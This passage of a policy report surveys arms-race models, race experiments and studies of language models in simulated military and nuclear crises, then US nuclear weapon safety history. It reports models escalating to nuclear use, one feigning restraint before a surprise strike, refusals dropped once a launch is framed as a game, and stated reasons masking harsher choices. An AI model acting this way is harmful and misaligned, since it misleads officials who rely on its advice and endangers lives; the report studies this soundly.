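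The example assumes that a state makes an unbiased guess when it cannot observe its rival's capabilities, but Kreps expects states to assume the worst. If a government always believes its rival is close behind, secrecy always gives it the incentives of a close race, and the averages understate the case for openness.

### When danger stops a race

A race may also end because the racers become afraid of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. More development raises a firm's income at its rival's expense, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' income. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time that

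m(t) ≤ h(t).

Here m is the rate at which a little more development would raise a firm's income if its rival made no further progress, and h is the risk of disaster per unit of time.

Danger does make these firms stop, but perhaps very late. In one example by Fudenberg and Koh, income grows at a rate of 0.3 from a firm's own progress and 0.5 from the market share it takes from its rival. The risk of disaster starts at 0.2 and keeps rising. The firms can continue for about 3.5 units of time, and the model's formulas give a 78 per cent chance of disaster in that period. If market shares did not depend on who was ahead, both firms would stop after about 1 unit, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

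Even this late restraint depends on good monitoring. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, stopping first is never better than racing forever, so both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first.

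In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Firms develop at a speed of at most 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and in the simplest version that risk is a constant h. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its income, and b the rate at which its rival's development lowers it. In this version, two equally advanced firms face one of three situations.

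| Risk of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| h < (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| h > (1 − g)a | Keeping pace, but not a permanent race at full speed |

With a = 2, b = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 0.9 of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would restrain the firms. Faster safety research helps here because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. In the weapon example it backfired because it made a dangerous version just tolerable enough to use. Funders of safety research should therefore ask whether the research lets a state advance without danger or only makes the state willing to accept some.

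In this model, restraint requires the leader to slow down and let its rival catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research allows. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because the pause would be long and its existing technology would stay dangerous throughout. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

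Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a period L can race during that time and gain a lead of L(1 − g). If firms doing safety research advance at half of full speed (g = 0.5), a year of secrecy yields a lead worth six months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, the firms can keep pace with each other while doing safety research only if L is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators monitor a company's internal models. This is consistent with the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who ask what happens when a state learns how strong its rival is. Restraint requires a state to learn whether its rival is keeping its word, which inspectors might be able to confirm without publishing every capability.

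### Two views of a catastrophe that everyone would share

Roussel and colleagues give explicit conditions under which a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Let C be the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. Besides carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses, by a factor k. A state pauses if its rival pauses and

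C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − 1/k) × q − 1.

It pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (k − 1) × q − 1.

When the winner takes everything and the stronger state is fairly sure to win, k is about 4.5. The next table applies the formulas to two equal states and to a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning.

| A state pauses if C is at least | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
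| when its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| even when its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If both governments think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, two equal states can sustain either a mutual pause or a mutual race, depending on what each expects of the other. If one state has a lead instead, it pauses and the laggard races. The laggard wins about 38 per cent of the time, so the total risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in a mutual race and zero in a mutual pause. The lead therefore makes the leader more careful and the laggard less careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable laggard that hates its rival also takes more risk, but the leader does not become more careful and may take more risk too.

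The thresholds also fall when the outcome is less predictable. If the uncertainty doubles, equal states need a C of about 0.8 to pause together and about 2.2 to pause alone. This agrees with the finding that less decisive races are safer.

Tan is much more pessimistic. A state can pay I to deploy AGI first, which brings a prize V if the AI is safe and a loss D to both states if it is not. The AI is safe with probability s. If the rival would otherwise deploy an equally risky AI, and the loser gets nothing, a state prefers to go first when V > I/s. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V > (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Between these limits lies what Tan calls the suicide region:

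I/s < V < (I + (1 − s)D)/s.

If I = 10, s = 0.8 and D = 200, the limits are 12.5 and 62.5. For a prize worth 50, a state that deploys expects to lose 10, while a state that waits for its rival to deploy expects to lose 40. Both therefore rush to deploy despite the expected loss. Doubling D would raise the upper limit to 112.5 and leave the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

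If each state believes it is more careful than its rival, each has an extra motive to deploy first. Suppose a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then seems to reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than the cost of 10. The state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it increases with the size of the catastrophe.

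Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to rush. If the loser received 40 per cent of it, the smallest prize that would make a state rush would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. With equal shares, no prize would make a state rush.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about whether a pause lowers the danger. Tan assumes that it doesn't. This assumption fits the last weeks of a race, when a rival has a finished system and is about to use it, but it is less convincing years earlier, when both sides still have time to learn and watch each other.

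### Racing for a lead to spend on safety

Several of these results seem to show that a state can act more safely when it is far ahead. The leader in Armstrong's model uses its lead for safety, and the leader in the table above will pause even if its rival races. Tan adds that a leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. One could conclude that a careful state should race now, build a large lead and use it for safety before the most dangerous step.

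The argument appeals to anyone who believes that coming second would be intolerable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't." It also reports that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

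A first difficulty is that America's lead may be too short. People in and around the Trump administration put it at roughly six months. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule. At the rates in that scenario, a six-month delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 59 per cent at best. These figures are illustrative and describe companies rather than states, but they suggest that a lead of a few months would provide only a small part of the safety that coordination would.

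In reply, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind would then have good reason to attack the leader's project before it was finished. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough to leave time for safety work is therefore also the one most likely to provoke an attack.

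They also argue that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and that losing control is most likely when progress is that rapid. Racing adds pressure to build the system before anyone can adequately control it. Even a successful project would give the system's controllers so much power that it could undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

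Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it expects the other to. Two equal states with a C of 3 face this dilemma in the table above.

The reply is a stronger objection to a sprint for dominance than to keeping an existing lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of staying generally ahead of China in technology. The reply also does not apply to most military AI, because no government would risk a war to stop a rival from buying better software for sorting satellite images. For such systems, a modest lead may well give a state time to test, if its commanders use that time for it.

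### Which assumptions could be measured

Many of these disagreements are about quantities that researchers could measure, at least for ordinary weapons. They could record how quickly faults disappear as trials continue, which would show how much safety a state gains by waiting. War games and combat records could show how much a small technical advantage raises the chance of winning. To test risk compensation directly, historians could check whether armed forces fielded a weapon sooner, or used it more boldly, after engineers had fixed a dangerous fault.

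Researchers can also measure how long a rival can hide its progress. For companies, evaluators can compare the date a model was first used internally with the date outsiders learned of it. For armed forces, the evidence may stay secret for decades. Researchers can survey officials on how they would rank a rival's victory against a shared disaster, though answers given in peacetime may not predict what officials would do in a crisis.

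Nobody can measure in advance whether superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, or how likely its developers would be to lose control. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of experts, and Gan's 75 per cent comes from a published scenario. The choice between Tan's pessimism and the hope of a voluntary pause depends heavily on such judgements, so a government can use the models to work out what follows from its beliefs about AGI, but not to decide what to believe.

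## Experiments and surveys: what people and AI models do when they compete

Researchers can put people or AI models into a small artificial race or crisis and record the participants' choices. They use this method because they can't rerun a real arms race without the rival to see what changes.

### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model by Han and colleagues into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each player represented a company racing against one other player's. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

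Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a further 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a setback could wipe out everything a winner had earned in the race. The risk of this grew with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

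The next table shows what a player could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, a player who always chooses Unsafe earns more than one who always chooses Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, two players who choose Safe earn far more than two who choose Unsafe.

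Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing how the first players behaved, chose it 64 per cent of the time.

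A ninefold increase in the danger to the player reduced unsafe play by only about 8 percentage points. This weakens the argument that states stay careful because they fear their own failures. But players who suffered a setback lost a few pounds at most, and a government that could lose an army has far more reason to pay attention to the danger.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, which would raise an even chance to about two in three. People who began with an Unsafe move also tended to choose Unsafe later, though this link was weaker.

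The title's claim about falling behind has less support. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could be due to chance. In the more detailed analyses, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only after a round in which both had chosen Safe. This result was statistically significant in one of the four analyses that included race position.

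The rules also gave trailing players a good reason to choose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so one who expected to lose gained 1.4 units from every Unsafe move and risked nothing. By contrast, a state that fields a badly tested weapon can lose the race and still suffer an accident. The idea that competitors take more risks when they are behind remains plausible, because it agrees with the formal models of a capable laggard and the paper reviews earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning.

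To interpret their results, the researchers built an imitation model like that of Han and colleagues. If imitation is strong, the model predicts that players will open with Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and with Safe when it is 90 per cent, and then copy their rival. The version that best fits the real players has weak imitation and a lot of random behaviour, so it explains only part of what they did.

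Every group faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. It also left out shared risk, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the shortcuts. Players tended to answer a rival's shortcut with their own, which is probably the finding most relevant to a defence ministry. But the players saw every move their rival made, whereas a ministry has to guess how carefully a foreign army tests its software.

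### Role-play with governments and companies

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments, but the roles are more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI, participants act as governments and leading AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew lessons from 43 games run over four years. They report that racing made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

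These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and they did not compare these games with ones in which nobody raced. The designers also decided how dangerous a hasty AI project would be, so the exercise can show how people react once they believe racing is dangerous and how hard they find it to trust each other, but not how large the danger is. It is more useful to a ministry as training than as a forecast.

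### The first crisis games with language models

Other researchers have let language models make the decisions in simulated crises. These simulations address shared risk by testing whether the models that armed forces might use would make a confrontation more dangerous. They do not test whether racing makes developers careless.

This worry predates chatbots. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the American military first tried replacing human players in wargames with computer programs, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased.

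One of the first studies of language models, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight simulated nations interacted for 14 days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and all were prone to arms races. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear choices were rare, but most models made some.

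That study had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic research, and put them in 48 teams. They gave these teams and three OpenAI models the same fictional crisis, in which a large group of Chinese militia boats confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Players recommended a response to the president and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they had to decide what to do after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews.

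GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting, and all three models favoured a surge in arms production after the accident.

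The models also responded oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's orders, which were to protect American lives first, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. When a model wrote out a discussion among team members, the members agreed in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A ministry that used such a model to rehearse a debate among its advisers would learn little about how real advisers might disagree.

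### Newer models in nuclear crises

Developers have since replaced those models several times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only that leader knew it was accidental.

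The next table shows how often each model reached at least a given level of escalation, as a share of the times it led a state.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because simulated accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. This is a small-scale example of inadvertent escalation, because the accidents would have mattered much less if the model had been acting cautiously. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate.

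GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost all four matches against other models without a deadline, but won six out of eight with one. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the next, when Gemini expected a conventional attack. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

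No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

A much larger test had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM, another Chinese model). Almost all of these recommended threats. Each model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of its answers,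 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count single answers, which explains only part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of such games, well below the figures in the table. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models had to defeat an opponent in a game that always produced a winner, while Jensen and colleagues' models advised on one decision and did not have to deal with the consequences. The two studies also tested different versions of the models. If competitive framing has this much effect, a ministry cannot assume that a model that gives moderate answers to single questions will stay moderate through a long contest.

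Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were unreliable. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This share ranged from 13 per cent for Gemini to 42 per cent for DeepSeek. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A ministry could turn it down, which would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

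Models' advice also varies with the country they are advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since the models often mentioned each state's policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

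*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest over a fictional resource in which only one side has nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave inside planning software.

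Unlike the studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. It used six models and groups of American graduate students who had taken part in exercises on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Only one group of students played each country or organisation, so a second group might also have chosen differently from the first.

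Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices also became more severe, so the exercises themselves probably caused part of the increase. Yet the models mostly cited stability, cooperation and reducing risk as reasons for their decisions. An official who checked only the reasons a model gave might not notice that its recommendations were becoming more severe.

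Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In those states, the realistic danger is that a model shapes the options that reach a leader. None of these studies tested whether experienced staff would notice and reject a model's bad advice, but they give a ministry good reason to test a model many times, in long scenarios and with varied wording, before using it in crisis planning.

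### Arms races as choices for a language model

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models handle the dilemma behind an arms race. It gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios in which two parties must each choose without knowing what the other will do. In one, a mid-sized state and its main rival both have prototypes of drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. The state's defence minister can accept verifiable limits or press ahead.

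This scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, like the example of two states that can skip tests. The worst outcome for a state is to accept limits while its rival accelerates and gains control of the air. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

The benchmark has 490 scenarios with this structure, most of them about matters other than weapons, such as clinical trials or company policy. On average, two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. The models did better in games of chicken, where a clash between two aggressive players is the worst outcome for both, and reached an outcome that was best for the two sides together 77 per cent of the time. The formal models also predict more restraint when a disaster would hurt the racers themselves badly enough.

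A model with a high score is not necessarily a good adviser for a ministry, because the scores come from pairing each model with itself, and two rival states may well use different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results in the prisoner's dilemmas fell by 13 percentage points, and the most cooperative models lost the most. If a minister followed one model's advice to accept limits while the rival's model recommended acceleration, the minister would get the outcome that the scenario describes as the worst.

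The models' choices also depended on how the problem was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to stories about prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken reduced socially good outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When the stories were removed and only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma remained, both sides defected about 91 per cent of the time. Staff who describe a standoff in words could therefore get more cooperative advice than staff who give the same model a table of payoffs.

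Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the results. The most effective was to tell each model that a respected mediator had recommended a particular action, which raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. The recommended action was the cooperative one, so this mainly shows that models follow trusted advice. Some promises made outcomes worse. When the prompt said that the other side had promised to back down in a game of chicken, many models did not back down themselves. Clashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent after an informal promise and to 38 per cent after a binding contract.

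The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues includes 25 scenarios about arms control. GLM and Gemini agreed to cooperate about 30 per cent of the time, and ERNIE, the most cooperative model, agreed 59 per cent of the time. These figures probably understate the models' willingness to cooperate, because the models could only say yes or no. In a small follow-up, the researchers let them reject both options and suggest something else. They did so in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, which is what real negotiators spend most of their time on.

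### What experts expect and what would make them use AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or "state-like actors" racing for advantage release unsafe and error-prone systems.

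If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts expect competitive dynamics to be among the most harmful of the 24 risks. Their average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest. On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6 per cent. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold.

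The experts were more hopeful about a future in which governments and companies adopt practical safety measures. They still gave five risks, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. The panel apparently thinks such measures can make a race much less dangerous, even if the race continues.

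These are opinions about an unfamiliar future, and the question combined companies with states. The answers suggest that specialists consider competition a serious source of danger, but the numbers are too rough for a ministry to use in planning. The experts also named national security as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

The people who would order and use military AI may have different priorities from AI specialists. The wargame by Lamparth and colleagues offers some evidence, because its 214 players included people with military experience. The researchers told some teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well the crew had been trained to use it. Neither detectably changed the teams' recommendations. But teams responded differently to a China that sought to escalate than to one that wanted to preserve the status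 quo.

The game had only 48 teams, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it covered a single crisis. But the result is worrying for anyone who hopes commanders will use only systems they have reason to trust. Testing and evaluation can limit the use of a faulty weapon only if the people deciding whether to use it heed the test results.

Other evidence suggests that some governments may value a loss of control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) on how people see nuclear threats backed by automated systems. Such threats may be more credible because they leave less room for a human to back down. A government that wanted a rival to believe its threats would then have a reason to give up some of the control that keeps its own forces safe.

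## The nuclear arms race: safety devices, accidents and false alarms

For more than forty years, the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide how much control over their nuclear weapons to give up to make their threats credible. Their arms race is the best-documented test of whether rivals make dangerous weapons safe. An accidental nuclear explosion would most likely have happened on the owner's territory or an ally's, so each state faced an enormous risk from its own weapons. If that kind of risk makes states careful, it should have done so in this race. Most of the evidence is American because the United States has declassified far more records than Russia has.

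### Always and never

American governments wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never explode otherwise, whether through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, named its documentary *Always/Never* after this demand. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) calls it the "always/never dilemma", a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver, and argues that politicians had asked military commanders "to do the impossible".

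Making a nuclear weapon safer can make it less reliable, because most safety devices work by keeping the weapon from firing, and any of them can jam. Suppose a warhead has one switch between its battery and its detonators. One crash in 1,000 closes the switch by mistake, and the switch fails to close on one real order in 100. Adding a second, independent switch lowers the chance that a crash arms the warhead to one in a million, but it raises the share of warheads that would fail in war from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

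Timing is also a problem. William Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about thirty years and wrote the laboratory's internal history of the subject, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). He explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way. But a lock against unauthorised use should open as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready. Someone has to choose between safety and readiness for the period in between.

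The armed forces usually chose readiness over safety. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, found that Cold War programmes had prioritised maximum missile range and explosive power for a given weight over safety. Official policy was to maximise safety "consistent with operational requirements".

### Safety inside the warhead

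Crews carried the nuclear material for early American bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it during the flight, so a crash before that point could not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers later sealed the material inside the weapon because sealed weapons were easier to maintain and could go on missiles, where nobody can insert a capsule in flight (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). The change improved the armed forces' readiness, but designers had to find another way to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

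Their main answer was one-point safety. A nuclear weapon's chemical explosive has to go off evenly around the core to squeeze it and start the chain reaction. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off the explosive at a single point, as a crash or fire might, causes practically no nuclear explosion. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *75 Years of Weapons Advances* (2019), the idea dates from the mid-1950s, when the physicist Harold Agnew visited an Air Force base and was alarmed at how casually the airmen handled the bombs.

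Tests soon showed that the alarm was justified. *Before After Above Ground Testing Was Banned LLNL* (2025), a list compiled by Tri-Valley CAREs, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, includes several 1958 tests of the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. One test that should have produced no nuclear yield produced the equivalent of about 24 tons of TNT, and another reached 115 tons.

A moratorium on nuclear testing began at the end of that October. Los Alamos used the pause to study the puzzling results through experiments with too little nuclear material for a real explosion. It had answered the most urgent questions by April 1960, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hydronuclear experiments* reports that some necessary design changes had to wait until full testing resumed at the end of 1961. The rivals' restraint therefore gave designers time to look for faults, but it also delayed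 some of the repairs.

A safety device can also stop a weapon from working, as happened with the Polaris warhead. Its designers put a neutron-absorbing wire in the core and added a mechanism to pull the wire out before use. After long storage the wire tended to break instead of coming out, and for a time much of the American submarine fleet carried defective warheads. In 1968 the Pentagon ruled out such devices by requiring that the weapon's design itself provide the protection. If the high explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT had to be less than one in a million.

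Another danger was that a fire or crash could send current down the wrong wire. In 1972 Sandia developed a remedy that seals the firing circuit behind a barrier with two "strong links", switches that stay open through most accidents. One closes only on a coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. In a fire, a "weak link" inside the barrier, such as a capacitor, fails and disables the warhead before the strong links can fail.

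The House Armed Services Committee panel called this system relatively simple and inexpensive. It entered service in 1977, yet only 52 per cent of American weapons had it by 1990, because improving old weapons had a lower budget priority than producing new ones. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, had warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, reports that officials mostly responded with delays. Sandia's engineers took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to Washington to make their case. Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official who had promoted coded locks while at Sandia, was among those who reacted angrily. Military officials thought there was already "enough safety", Stevens recalled in another National Security Archive collection.

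One of the weapons that worried Sandia was a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood on runways ready for take-off. Engineers had feared since 1974 that a fire on board could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon took the missile off those bombers in June 1990, after a senator took up the matter, the laboratories' directors testified and *The Washington Post* published the story. The Soviet threat had faded by then, so removing the missile was also a smaller military sacrifice than it would have been in 1974.

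The new switches did not always make a weapon safer in use. The first bomb to have them was carried by ageing F-4 fighters in Europe, which could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it on the ground, as late as was practical. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert without one of the bomb's two main safeguards.

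### The price of a safer explosive

A warhead's chemical explosive can do great harm without any nuclear yield, because its detonation turns plutonium into fine dust that people inhale. The panel estimated that one warhead could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres. Insensitive high explosive reduces this danger because it burns without exploding and needs an impact at 1,200 miles per hour or more to detonate, compared with about 100 for ordinary explosive. But it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead must be heavier or less powerful.

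Los Alamos began research on such explosives in the 1950s, and the first weapons to use one entered service in 1979. In 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had it. Artillery shells had little room for it, but in 1983 the designers of the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, could have used the safer explosive. They would have had to accept a modest loss of explosive power, give up perhaps 10 per cent of the missile's range, or have the missile carry seven warheads instead of eight.

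Officials kept the ordinary explosive in the W88 warhead. They thought a safer one would make very little difference because submarine missiles are kept far from other traffic. The panel was less sure, since the warheads sit around a rocket motor that can detonate, and a crane might drop the missile during loading. In May 1990 the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, insisted that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed", the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

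In this trade-off between safety and performance, the United States was unwilling to give up one warhead in eight for protection against an unlikely accident, even though the victims would have been Americans living near the bases. The Los Alamos Study Group is critical of the laboratories, but its *Nuclear Weapons Safety* says that retiring weapons and handling them better later resolved most of the panel's concerns, and that Drell no longer thought new warhead designs were worth their cost. The W88 is still in service. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop Report Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes a 2003 presidential directive on weapon safety, which the government's nuclear agency took as a reason to work towards a stockpile that uses only insensitive explosive.

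### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in December 1960 with Agnew as their scientific adviser. They found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and very few American soldiers guarding them. Agnew realised that a coded switch Sandia had developed could make the bombs unusable until the president released the code.

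The armed forces feared that a lock might make a weapon unusable in war. According to Stevens, they insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, and some of the troops who received the first locks deeply resented them. President Kennedy overruled these objections, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. The first lock kits reached Air Force units within about seven months of their funding, far faster than the improvements inside the warheads. But in 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on simple mechanical combination locks.

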